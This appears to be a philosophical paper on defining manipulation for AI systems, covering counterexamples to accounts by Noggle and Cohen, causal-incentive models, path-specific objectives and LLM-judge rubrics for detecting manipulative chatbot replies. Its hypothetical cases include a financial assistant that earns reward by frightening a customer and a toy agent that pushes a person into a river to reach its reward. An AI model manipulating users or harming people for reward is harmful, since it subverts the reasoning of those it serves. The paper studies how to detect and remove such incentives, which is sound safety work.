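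The case of the *grumpy passer-by* challenges the claim, which Noggle accepts, that all deception is manipulation. A stranger asks Smith whether the street leads to the market, and Smith, who is in a bad mood, falsely says he doesn't know. Cohen thinks Smith lies without manipulating anyone, because he has no scheme involving the stranger and needs no insight into the stranger's mind. But Smith lies because he expects a truthful answer to lead to another question, so he has thought a little about how the stranger will react. A defender of the claim can therefore call this a trivial case of manipulation. That still sounds odd, but excluding simple lies from the definition would be worse, because a simple lie can be part of an elaborate manipulation. A developer who already wants to stop an assistant from lying would lose little by counting such lies as manipulation.

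The *camping trip* is a more serious problem. Cohen takes the case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill and uses it against Noggle's claim that manipulative pressure works through akrasia. A couple are discussing whether to take the family camping, which only one of them wants to do. That partner calls out to ask the children who wants to go, and they cheer. The reluctant partner correctly judges that going is now better than disappointing them. Suppose staying at home was worth 6 to him and the trip 4. If the children's disappointment takes 3 off staying at home, it is now worth only 3, so the trip is the better choice. His partner has manipulated him even though he has made no mistake.

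A defender could say that the mistake account defines only *psychological* manipulation, which works by changing someone's mind, and not *situational* manipulation, which works by changing her situation. Noggle (2021) draws this distinction in *Manipulation in Politics*, using the example of a man whom a psychiatric clinic has refused to admit. He climbs a water tower, and the police talk him down, take him for a suicide risk and bring him back to the clinic, which now admits him. He manipulates the police psychologically, by giving them a false belief, and the admitting officer situationally, by leaving her no real alternative. The camping trip looks situational. Barnhill calls such cases "manipulation via an ideal response" and, according to Harrison's review of the 2014 collection *Manipulation*, also sets them aside.

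This saves the definition by narrowing it. Cohen objects that people use the word for both kinds and that no sharp line separates them. Iago changes Othello's situation by dropping a handkerchief where it will mislead him, but he does so to change Othello's mind.

We could instead add a second clause for people who deliberately attach bad consequences to refusing, but that would also cover a union that threatens to strike and a library that fines people for late books. The partner seems different because the couple had not yet decided and the children should have been left out of it, so the partner wasn't *entitled* to attach those consequences. A clause about entitlement gives the right answer, but "entitled" is an evaluative word. A defender of shapelessness would predict this kind of repair, and it makes the camping trip the strongest of the four cases.

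Cohen's *hurried friend* is also a counterexample to Noggle's account of pressure. A man can't decide between two options, although one is clearly better for him and he would eventually choose it. His friend fears he will wait too long and lose the chance, so she badgers him until he shouts that he'll take it. Cohen considers this manipulative, even though the man made no mistake, since he chose the right option and would have chosen it anyway.

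A defender can reply that the mistake was in the process. The man took the option because he wanted the badgering to stop, when he should have taken it because it was best and might soon disappear. Noggle's 2025 definition covers mistakes in mental processes as well as in mental states. The philosopher Massimo Renzo similarly allows that a manipulated person may do what she has reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

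This reply is good but not conclusive. The man's dithering was already a faulty process, and his friend ended it. She made his reasoning worse compared with calm deliberation, but she may have improved it compared with another week of dithering. The definition doesn't specify which comparison to make.

### The word that sets the standard

All these definitions contain a word that sets a standard. For Stern it is "subvert", for Sunstein "sufficiently", for Noggle "mistake" and for Tarsney "semi-ideal". To tell that someone has subverted another person's reasoning, and not just changed it, we need some idea of how the reasoning ought to go. A program could apply one of these definitions only after someone had spelled out the standard.

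Cohen argues that people must already understand manipulation to apply such definitions. In one of his examples, Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. He truthfully tells her that she would meet useful people there, but he hopes she will bring a friend he wants to date. In a second version, David knows that Dina is interested in him, and he approaches her with the same advice and the same hope. Cohen finds only the second version manipulative, and he points out that nothing in Gorin's definition implies that it matters who started the conversation.

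That is a fair criticism of Gorin's definition, but it doesn't rule out a better one. Who spoke first and whether Dina is interested in David are descriptive facts, so a longer definition could include them. The standard itself is a bigger obstacle, and philosophers have suggested different sources for it.

One option is to use *the influencer's own ideals*, as Noggle's early account does, along with one by the philosopher Claudia Mills. Another is to use *prevailing norms* about how people may influence each other, which is how Cohen interprets Sunstein's "sufficiently". A third is to use an *objective standard* of rationality, as the philosopher Jason Hanna does.

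These can give different verdicts on the same conduct. Suppose Leo sells flood insurance and shows Priya a frightening film that makes her very worried. In one version, the chance of a flood is 1 in 5,000 a year, but Leo sincerely believes everyone should be very worried about it. In the other, the chance is 1 in 20 a year, but Leo thinks it is negligible and believes he is giving Priya a groundless fear. In both versions, all the insurers in town show films like this, and local people accept it.

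| Standard | Leo overestimates a risk of 1 in 5,000 | Leo underestimates a risk of 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Leo's own ideals | Not manipulative | Manipulative |
| Prevailing norms in the town | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Objective standard | Manipulative | Not manipulative |

Using the influencer's ideals as the standard has an advantage, because those ideals are psychological facts. We can ask what Leo thinks Priya should fear without deciding whether he is right. Lying is similar, since a liar says what he believes to be false even if it turns out to be true. But this standard excuses sincere fanatics. It also excuses people who never consider whether their influence is any good, although the philosopher Marcia Baron argues that such recklessness can be manipulative.

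Defining manipulation by the manipulator's ideals works even less well for software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different notifications and keeps the ones that increase some target behaviour, such as time spent on a platform. The algorithm need not represent what its users ought to feel. We could use the designers' ideals instead, but the designers may never have seen the notifications it chose.

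Prevailing norms are descriptive too, since researchers could survey people to find out what they accept. They explain why a high opening price seems innocent in a market where everyone haggles. But they fail in the same way as the test of whether most people would object to Nora's flattery, because a bad practice counts as innocent once enough people get used to it. Cohen doubts anyone could write the norms down in full, because they vary with the relationship, setting and personalities involved. People have also had little time to develop norms for conversations with chatbots.

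An objective standard applies to both fanatics and algorithms. On its own, it would also apply to an honest adviser who happened to be wrong, so a definition for human beings would also need to mention intention or recklessness. It is harder to say what the standard is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several notions of reason that might be relevant, including objective, subjective, procedural, prudential and moral ones, and these can conflict.

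Noggle argues that cafeteria customers who pick healthier food because it is at eye level are responding to something unimportant, and so fall short of an ideal of rationality. Cohen replies that someone with a short lunch break does well to take the first acceptable thing he sees. They agree about what the customers do but reach different verdicts because Noggle judges them as ideal reasoners and Cohen judges them as people with limited time and attention.

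Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent about whether the influencer's standard or an objective one matters. If she is right, no single standard will match every use of the word "manipulation", which would count against any definition meant to capture the ordinary concept exactly. This would matter less to a developer who wanted an explication, a more precise concept to use in place of the ordinary one. The developer could choose an objective standard because it is the easiest to apply to software, and state which uses of the word it excludes.

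### Is a standard of reasoning easier to formalize than a moral one?

Some standards of reasoning already have a precise form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. The two statements contain the same information, so a common principle of rational choice requires the same decision in both cases. If *m* and *m′* are two messages, the principle is

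choice(*m*) = choice(*m′*) whenever information(*m*) = information(*m′*)

Without relying on any moral views, a researcher could test whether a message's effect depends on its framing by giving one group of people the original and another group an equivalent version. Probability theory supplies similar rules for beliefs. For example, nobody should be more confident that there will be both a flood and a power cut than that there will be a flood. We can also test for akrasia fairly clearly by comparing what someone did with what she judged best, provided that we can find out her judgment separately from her choice. Moral philosophers have no equally precise and widely accepted rule for deciding whether an act is cruel or unfair.

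These rules don't define manipulation, however. People often break them without being manipulated. A doctor who gives both figures still has to mention one first, and the order alone might affect what the patient decides. The rules also miss many cases of manipulation. Othello's beliefs could all be consistent with each other and still be false, and Jacques might break none of the rules while James leads him to his death.

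Some of the gaps are easy to fill in principle. Whether a belief is false is often a factual question. Whether a consideration is relevant to someone's choice depends partly on her goals, which are also facts, though a program may have trouble discovering them. Emotions are more difficult. How much fear a flood warrants depends mainly on how likely it is and how much damage it would do, so a rough formula might be possible. How guilty someone should feel about forgetting her brother's birthday, however, depends on how wrong it was to forget.

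The standard of reasoning for guilt includes a moral standard. Noggle says it doesn't seem manipulative to try to make someone feel guilty about something clearly immoral. We therefore need to know whether the person did something wrong, and how serious it was, to tell a guilt trip from a fair reproach. That may not be enough, because Cohen argues that someone can "rub it in" manipulatively even when the guilt is deserved.

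Replacing a moral standard with a standard of reasoning therefore makes some kinds of manipulation easier to define but leaves others about as hard as before. A developer could test for framing effects using only the information in a message and the choices people make, but a test for guilt trips would still require deciding what people ought to feel guilty about.

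## The case for defining manipulation by causal structure

Definitions that appeal to mistakes or faulty reasoning need a standard for how people ought to think and feel. A causal definition might not need one, because it depends on how an agent earns its reward. If Ana's financial assistant earns more reward by frightening her, we can establish that without deciding how frightened she ought to be.

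A *structural definition* of manipulation uses only the variables, arrows and probabilities in a causal model. Once a developer has written the model down, a program can compute the verdict and an auditor can repeat the computation. If the auditor prefers a different model and gets a different answer, the two can look for the arrow or probability they disagree about. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, defend causal models of harm on similar grounds. They think people can't properly debate whether someone suffered harm until they have made the causal structure explicit, though they don't claim that a model settles the question.

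Sometimes the diagram alone can show whether an incentive is possible. In Ana's case, the diagram was message → alarm → switch → reward. Farquhar and colleagues rely on a result by Everitt and colleagues about diagrams with a single decision. In such a diagram, an agent can have an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. The assistant could therefore have an incentive to control Ana's alarm. Whether it does depends on the numbers in the model, since it would gain nothing by alarming people who switched just as often when they were calm.

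### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues found four axes in earlier accounts of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A causal model can express some of these much better than others.

A system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. Causal influence diagrams are best at representing incentives. But an incentive isn't enough for manipulation, because a poorly trained system may never learn to alarm people, even if doing so would increase its reward. An incentive isn't strictly necessary either, because an untrained system producing random messages has a tiny chance of sending a thoroughly manipulative one.

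*Intent* separates accidents from systematic behaviour. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition by Hal Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. A causal model can represent the alternatives and the benefit, but what the system foresees depends on its internal model of the world, which researchers often can't inspect. Oddly, the definition also implies that if the assistant can observe whether Ana switches but not whether she is alarmed, it can intend the switch without intending the alarm.

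Researchers could instead look at how the assistant adapts. Carroll and colleagues mention a proposal by Kenton and co-authors to treat a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions affected the world differently. In Ana's case, researchers might retrain the assistant in a simulation where alarmed customers were *less* likely to switch. If it stopped sending alarming messages, that would be good evidence that it had been using alarm to get customers to switch.

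*Covertness* is the degree to which someone is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. A modeller could add a node for what Ana believes about the assistant, but would first have to decide whether she must be unaware of the assistant's goal, its method, how the company trained it, or the fact that a program is involved at all. Asking Ana what she is aware of isn't reliable, because she may misunderstand the system or agree with whatever the question suggests.

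Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. If someone knows about an influence, they classify it as persuasion when she accepts it and coercion when she doesn't. This would mean that a teenager who nags his parents for a phone is coercing them, which seems wrong. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, more cautiously treat covertness only as a proxy, because people can know that someone is guilt-tripping them. They use it alongside incentive and intent to explain what "purposefully manipulative" techniques might be in European law.

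*Harm* is the hardest ingredient to express, because it requires a comparison with how the person would otherwise have fared. Carroll and colleagues point out that the choice of comparison can hide a value judgment. To find out whether a recommender system harmed someone's political views, we might ask how those views would have developed without it. But "without it" could mean with random posts, with the newest posts first, with a competitor's system or with no platform at all. The person's views might also have become more extreme anyway.

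Some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a program that chooses the order of maths exercises to improve what students learn would then count as manipulative. Changing students' beliefs is the whole purpose of the program, and the students may have asked for it.

### Delicate states and path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues try to remove the incentive to manipulate people without defining manipulation. A developer first marks the delicate parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs. Ana's alarm is delicate because nobody has a formula for how alarmed she should be and the assistant could easily frighten her for no good reason. The developer then trains the assistant with a *path-specific objective*, which doesn't count reward that the assistant obtains by changing how alarmed she is.

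Let *a* be the agent's action, *ā* a default action and *z* a value of the delicate state. For a single decision, the ordinary objective is

score(*a*) = Σ P(*z* | *a*) × E[reward | *a*, *z*]

where the sum runs over all values of *z*. The path-specific objective changes one term:

path-specific score(*a*) = Σ P(*z* | *ā*) × E[reward | *a*, *z*]

The probabilities of *z* now come from the default action, whatever the agent really does. The agent still gets credit for anything its action achieves by other routes, but it can't improve its score by changing *z*. (The published version also subtracts the expected reward under the default action, which is the same for every action and so doesn't affect the choice.)

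The developer has to choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues think the most principled option is to simulate what would happen to the delicate state under a policy the developer trusts. If that is too difficult, the developer can use a rule for how the state usually changes, or freeze it at its current value.

They tested the method in a toy environment where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push him into a river. With the ordinary objective, the agent pushed him in and collected 10 points. When the researchers treated the person's position as delicate, the agent took the long path and collected 1. But if the person ended up in the river by accident, the agent took the short path. It responded to where he was without trying to move him. An assistant trained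 this way could similarly respond to alarm that Ana got from a newspaper.

Their second experiment simulated a recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

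So the method is safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, which means that side effects the agent has no incentive to produce are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but stays shut when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and encounter influences from many directions. But they also describe how this could fail. If the articles that most interested a user happened to be ones that radicalised him, a system whose only incentive was to interest him would radicalise him as a side effect.

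### Ana's savings in numbers

Suppose a calm message alarms Ana with probability 0.1 and an alarming message does so with probability 0.8. She switches accounts with probability 0.7 if she is alarmed and 0.3 if she isn't, and the assistant receives a reward of 1 if she switches. The ordinary scores are

calm: 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34

alarming: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

An assistant with the ordinary objective will therefore send the alarming message. If the developer makes the calm message the default and treats alarm as delicate, the probability of alarm stays at 0.1 in both calculations. Both messages then score 0.34, so the assistant no longer has an incentive to alarm Ana.

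The assistant now has no reason to prefer either message, because in this model a message can affect Ana only by alarming her. Suppose the model also has a direct arrow from the message to the switch, and a third message that compares the two accounts' interest rates. This message alarms Ana with probability 0.2, and she switches with probability 0.8 if she is alarmed and 0.5 if she isn't. The third message's ordinary score is 0.56, and its path-specific score is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53.

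| Message | Ordinary score | Path-specific score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Alarming | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Rate comparison | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

The alarming message still scores higher under the ordinary objective, but the comparison scores higher under the path-specific one. The method is attractive mainly because it removes the reward for frightening Ana and keeps most of the reward for informing her.

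We can also use the last column to define manipulation structurally. It shows how much more a message earns by changing Ana's alarm from its default level. A message could count as manipulative if this amount exceeds some threshold, such as 0.1. The alarming message would then be manipulative and the other two would not. Farquhar and colleagues don't propose this definition, but it has the advantages of a structural definition, because anyone with the model can compute and check the verdict.

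The verdict does depend on the default. If the company made the alarming message the default, that message would earn nothing extra through alarm and would count as innocent. The numbers may also be hard to get, since nobody can observe Ana's alarm directly. Farquhar and colleagues warn that experiments alone can't generally reveal path-specific effects once an agent makes a series of decisions, though a developer can calculate them in a simulation.

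### A true warning and an invented scare

Even with a sensible default and perfect measurements, the definition misclassifies some cases. Suppose a thief has obtained the password to Ana's account, and the assistant sends her an alarming message that tells her so and urges her to move her savings. Now suppose the assistant sends the same message when there is no thief. Ana can't tell the difference, so she reacts in the same way. The probabilities are 0.1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 in both cases, and the assistant earns 0.28 through her alarm. The definition therefore classifies both messages the same way, although only the false one is manipulative.

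Changing the threshold won't help. A structural definition is a function *F* that takes a causal model and returns a verdict:

verdict(*x*) = *F*(model of *x*)

If two situations have the same model, *F* must return the same verdict for both. Any structural definition applied to the four-node model will therefore misclassify at least one of the two messages.

A defender could deny that the verdicts should differ. If the assistant sends the true warning only because it gets paid when Ana switches, Gorin's definition counts this as manipulation too, since the thief isn't its reason for sending the warning. But we can change the example so that the assistant sends the warning only when it detects a thief. This dependence seems to matter, and the four-node model can't represent it because no arrow leads into the message.

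The obvious reply is to add a variable for whether there really is a thief, with an arrow from it to the message to show that the assistant has this information. The two cases then have different models, and a revised definition can count an alarming message as manipulative only when there is no thief.

Halpern (2014) made a similar reply in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, about examples that seem to refute a definition of causation he developed with Judea Pearl. He shows that the description of each example fits two different stories, that people have different intuitions about the two, and that adding variables to the model can distinguish them. A seeming counterexample may therefore show only that the modeller left out a variable.

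But we can construct another pair, this time with a thief in both cases. In one, the new account is safe. In the other, the thief also has the new account's password, and the assistant knows this but doesn't mention it. If we add a variable for the safety of the new account, we can then vary the timing. The assistant might send the warning at once, or hold it back for three days until Ana is boarding a plane and can't compare accounts. If we add a variable for the delay, we can suppose that Ana had asked not to hear from the assistant until then.

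Supervenience guarantees that a defender can always answer the latest pair, because there will be some descriptive difference between the two cases to add as a variable. But a definition needs more than this, as the following two claims show:

1. For every pair of cases with different verdicts, some set of variables distinguishes them.
2. Some finite set of variables distinguishes every pair of cases with different verdicts.

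Supervenience implies that for each case, some finite model is detailed enough. It doesn't follow that a single finite model is detailed enough for every case, just as every whole number has a larger one after it, but no whole number is larger than all the others. If manipulation is shapeless, there may be no single finite model detailed enough for all of them.

The pair of messages refutes every definition that uses the four-node model, but it doesn't prove that the second claim is false. Perhaps twenty or thirty variables would cover everything that matters to whether a financial message is manipulative. For larger models, the pair shows only that a defender has to argue that the list of variables is complete.

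### Refining the model

A developer could accept this and keep adding variables. This is most promising for a system with a narrow job. Ana's assistant sends one kind of message about one kind of decision, so its developer could collect complaints, find out which facts mattered, and add them to the model until new facts became rare. A general chatbot discusses marriages and medical treatment as well as savings, so its list of variables would probably keep growing.

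Each addition makes the definition harder to compute and check. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations of values. Beckers and colleagues note that deciding whether an act caused harm is intractable in general under their definition, but they aren't worried because they expect the models to be small. A developer who had to keep enlarging the model couldn't rely on it staying small.

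The modeller also has to decide which alternatives to include. The philosopher Jenn McDonald argues that a causal model is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities. An example from Beckers and colleagues shows how the choice of alternatives can change whether an action counts as strict harm. A self-driving car steers into a fence and injures Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more badly. If the model includes only these two options, the self-driving car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob says the car should have alerted him and that he could have avoided both collisions. If he is right and the modeller adds this option, the car strictly harmed him.

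The same could happen with Ana's warning. The assistant's alarming message looks justified if its only alternative was to say nothing about the thief, but it looks worse if a plain notice would have protected her just as well. An auditor who accepted the company's list of options might never notice that the plain message had been left out.

Some of the additional variables may also be evaluative. "There is a thief" is a descriptive fact, but most risks are a matter of degree. If there is a 1 in 500 chance that someone has Ana's password, the model can include that number, but the definition still has to specify how much alarm that risk justifies.

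### A human-set standard, as in definitions of harm

A developer could instead let people supply the standard and state it openly in the definition. Researchers who define harm have done this because they also found cases that have the same causal structure but differ in harm.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm by comparing what happened to someone with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action:

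harm = E[max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual))]

*U* measures how good an outcome is for the person, and the average is over what might have happened under the default. In one of their examples, half of all patients with a disease die without treatment. One drug cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, and a second cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients survive. But if the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for the first drug and 0.1 for the second, because half of the patients the second drug kills would have recovered without it.

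The formula doesn't specify the default action. Richens and colleagues leave that choice to whoever is asking about harm, who can also choose to count only the effects along certain causal paths. They need the second choice because of a pair of cases like Ana's two messages. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents another thief, Eve, from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The two cases have equivalent causal models, but Alice seems to harm Bob by robbing him and arguably doesn't harm him by shooting him. Richens and colleagues reach these verdicts by ignoring Alice's effect on Eve in the first case and including it in the second.

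Beckers and colleagues use a default *utility* instead, which is a level of wellbeing. On their definition, an act harms someone only if it leaves them below this level and an alternative would have caused a better outcome. They compare Batman's decision not to give Robin golf clubs with his decision not to tip a waiter. The causal structure is the same, but Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, whereas a waiter in the United States expects a tip. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper, sets the default at 0.2 where people customarily tip 20%. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default. They regard this as an advantage, because people who disagree about whether an act was harmful can often trace their disagreement to the default.

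They are less happy about letting the modeller choose the paths, because they think it gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result. The same criticism applies to delicate states. If a company could decide which parts of Ana's mind counted as delicate, it could clear almost any message by leaving out the part the message affected.

Causation itself may need a similar parameter. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) adds considerations of what is normal to a structural-equations theory of causation. *Essential Structure for Causal Models* (2025) argues that realists about causation have reason to resist this, and proposes a principle about which models are apt. This dispute matters less for manipulation. Someone might hope that whether a spark caused a fire doesn't depend on human norms, but it would be surprising if whether a warning went too far didn't depend on them either.

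For Ana, the parameter could be an alarm limit. Let *s*(*r*) be the highest probability of alarm that a message is allowed to cause when the real risk is *r*. A message counts as manipulative if it earns reward by exceeding this limit. Suppose people agree on a limit of 0.8 when a thief has her password and 0.1 when nobody does. The true warning stays within its limit and the invented scare exceeds its own by 0.7, so the definition now classifies both correctly.

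The developer can use the same limit in training. Richens and colleagues subtract a multiple of the harm, λ, from an agent's objective, and we can do the same with excess alarm:

objective = expected reward − λ × max(0, P(alarm | message) − *s*(*r*))

With λ = 1, the true warning scores 0.62, which beats the calm message's 0.34. The invented scare scores 0.62 − 0.7 = −0.08, so when there is no thief the assistant prefers the calm message. Any λ above 0.4 gives the same result.

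Of the three responses, this is the best for judging individual messages, but the definition is no longer purely structural. It depends on a table of limits that people set by their sense of how much alarm is reasonable. A program can apply the definition if a few dozen entries are enough. But the table could grow as fast as the list of variables did if the right limit also depends on whether Ana has a weak heart, whether she has ignored three earlier warnings and whether she asked the assistant to be blunt.

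### Protecting Ana's alarm without defining manipulation

Finally, a developer could follow Farquhar and colleagues in treating Ana's alarm as delicate and not trying to decide which messages are manipulative. This removes the reward for alarming Ana with either the true warning or the invented scare. The identical models are then no objection, because the method does not depend on classifying the two messages the same way.

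This is also the objective's flaw. If a thief has Ana's password, the warning and the calm message both score 0.34, so the assistant has no reason to warn her. If the developer deducts anything for alarming messages, such as 0.01 because 1 customer in 100 complains, the assistant will always send the calm message. Rewarding the assistant for keeping Ana's money safe doesn't solve the problem, because in the four-node model the warning protects her money only by alarming her, and the path-specific objective gives no credit for anything achieved that way.

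The developer could protect Ana's alarm but not her beliefs. The assistant would then get credit for informing her about a real thief, but also for convincing her that an imaginary one existed, so it would need a separate rule against lying. If the developer protected her beliefs as well, the assistant would get no credit for teaching her anything. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical decision. The method therefore still requires human judgment, but much less of it, since the developer decides once which states to protect instead of assessing every message.

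How much the lost warnings matter depends on what the assistant is for. If Ana's bank has a separate fraud department that telephones customers, the assistant can leave the warnings to them, and Ana loses little by having her alarm protected. Losing the warnings would be unacceptable for a medical chatbot that has to persuade someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. Its developer would need something like the alarm limits, but people may find it easier to judge particular warnings than to write down a limit for every symptom.

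## The case for learning the concept from human judgments

People can often judge a case without being able to state the rule they follow. Most of us can tell when a friend is being sarcastic, but few could write instructions that would let a stranger do the same. If manipulation is like this, a developer might do better to collect people's judgments about particular conversations and train a model to predict them than to keep revising a definition.

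### Clusters, resemblances and trained perception

After criticising other philosophers' definitions, Cohen proposes that manipulation is a *cluster concept*. People apply such a concept when a case has enough of several features, none of which is required. Iago, for example, hides his aim, plays on Othello's insecurity, damages Othello's reasoning and ruins him. A teenager who nags her parents for a phone hides nothing, and the partner who asks the children about the camping trip leaves the other partner's reasoning intact. On the cluster view, both can still count as manipulation if enough other features are present.

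Cohen also thinks that people identify manipulation through a kind of perception, not by checking a list of conditions. Gorin, whose definition Cohen criticises, writes in a review that Cohen (2025) treats manipulation as beyond the reach of conceptual analysis, the traditional method of breaking a concept into simpler parts.

In 1995, the philosopher Felicia Ackerman applied William Alston's notion of *combinatorial vagueness* to manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, repeat Alston's explanation that several conditions affect whether a term applies, but nobody can sharply separate the combinations that are enough from those that aren't. "Bald" is vague in a simpler way, because it depends mainly on how much hair someone has. Each of the four features of Iago's conduct can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations. Having all four is clearly enough for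 manipulation and having none clearly isn't, but people may be unable to settle some of the other 14.

Jongepier and Klenk suggest that manipulative acts may be united by their resemblance to clear cases, even if they have no property in common. Ludwig Wittgenstein called this a *family resemblance*, since relatives can look alike without all having the same nose. A case is borderline when the resemblance is weak or unclear. Jongepier and Klenk think manipulation has some central cases, including Iago's treatment of Othello, though some philosophers doubt this because manipulation is so varied. They also borrow an analogy from the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell, that geologists study mountains even though nobody can give exact conditions for being one.

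A cluster concept need not be shapeless. If the four features were descriptive and the list were complete, someone could write down a verdict, including "unclear", for each of the 16 combinations, and a program could apply the table. The case for learning from examples is stronger if the list of features is very long, or if people respond to features they can't name.

McDowell thought that a kind person has a sensitivity to what situations call for, which she acquires through her upbringing and which no set of rules can capture. If recognising manipulation takes a similar sensitivity, people will teach it mainly by discussing examples.

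These philosophers' views support the modest idea that examples may convey the concept better than a definition. None of them proposes a classifier, which would receive only examples and verdicts, whereas McDowell's kind person has learned to care about other people's feelings.

### Fitting a model to labelled cases

Suppose a developer collects 5,000 conversations between customers and a financial assistant like Ana's. Several people read each conversation and mark it "manipulative" or "not manipulative", and the developer takes the majority verdict as its label. A language model then turns each conversation into a list of numbers, *x*, in such a way that conversations with similar meanings get similar lists even if they have few words in common. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

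p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The weights *w* and the constant *b* start out arbitrary, so the first probabilities are uninformative. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce a penalty, which is −ln p if people labelled the conversation manipulative and −ln(1 − p) if they didn't. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.2 to a conversation that people labelled manipulative, the penalty is 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.7 cuts the penalty to 0.36. After many such adjustments, the developer tests the classifier on conversations it wasn't trained on.

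The developer still has to decide what information to give the labellers and the classifier. Nora can use exactly the same words in every version of the flattery case, so a classifier that receives only her words must label every version the same way. Human labellers who saw only the words would do no better, because the right label depends on background information.

Some of this information is in the company's instructions to a chatbot or in the reasoning the chatbot writes before it answers. The company can show both to labellers, but an outside auditor may not have access to either.

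### Judging against a written rubric

A developer can also give a language model written instructions, called a *rubric*, that describe each manipulative tactic and include a few worked examples. The developer then asks the model whether a given reply contains the tactic. Researchers call a model used this way an *LLM judge*. They compare its answers with people's on a sample of replies and, if the two differ too often, revise the rubric without changing the model's weights.

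Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues with an LLM judge. Their rubric has eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making someone doubt her surroundings
- making someone doubt her own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

They chose these after asking experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics which cues most threaten people's ability to deliberate.

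A rubric reintroduces a descriptive definition. If a reply counts as manipulative whenever it contains one of the eight cues, the rubric is a definition with eight alternatives and is open to the usual kinds of counterexample. The list omits flattery like Nora's, and it includes appeals to guilt, so the wording of that item has to distinguish a guilt trip from a fair reproach.

The rules in *CogManip* show how far description can replace judgment. One sign of "obfuscation" is that the assistant avoids giving a clear answer for two or more turns in a row after the user has asked for one. A program could almost count this. But an honest assistant might also say "it depends" twice about an ambiguous contract, so the rule also requires that the assistant be deliberately playing down the consequences, which takes more interpretation to judge.

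Other items contain openly evaluative words. *CogManip* describes false urgency as creating "groundless" panic, and one form of sycophancy as "excessive" empathy, flattery or catering to the user. The rubric doesn't specify how much empathy is excessive, so the language model acting as judge relies on what it has learned from human writing. Unlike a program applying a formal definition, the model can at least produce an answer, and researchers can check whether people would give the same one.

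### Agreement beyond chance

That check is only as good as the human labels, so researchers first need to know how far people agree with each other. Raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose two people each label 100 messages and each marks 30 as manipulative:

| | Second labeller: manipulative | Second labeller: not manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| **First labeller: manipulative** | 20 | 10 |
| **First labeller: not manipulative** | 10 | 60 |

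They agree about 80 of the messages. But if each had chosen 30 messages at random, they would still have agreed about 58 on average, since 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. *Cohen's kappa*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the labellers filled:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

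A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The 0.52 is a better measure of this pair's agreement than the 80%, because both marked only 20 of the 40 messages that at least one of them marked as manipulative.

The correction matters more when manipulation is rare. If two labellers each marked 5 of 100 messages as manipulative and never chose the same one, they would agree on 90 messages, but kappa would be about −0.05. *Krippendorff's alpha*, another common measure, also corrects for chance and works with more than two labellers.

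### How well people and models agree about tactics

Early datasets used existing conversations. *MentalManip* (Wang et al., 2024) uses dialogue from films. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) describes it as 13,000 annotations for detecting fine-grained forms of mental manipulation. Film dialogue was convenient, but screenwriters usually want the audience to notice when one character manipulates another. Manipulation in films may therefore be easier to spot than manipulation by a chatbot that steers someone towards an expensive product.

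More recent studies examine chatbots directly. Akbulut and colleagues compared their judge's labels with those of two to five professors who study manipulation and related subjects, using only replies that plainly did or plainly didn't contain a given cue. The judge agreed with the professors 94.8% of the time. It found 93.8% of the replies that contained a cue, and 92.8% of the replies it flagged did contain one.

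For each cue, the researchers then collected up to 100 replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, which made the set harder by leaving out the obvious negatives. Two laypeople labelled each reply using written definitions and examples, and the updated judge agreed with them only 57.3% of the time. Experts reviewed a small number of these replies, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the laypeople.

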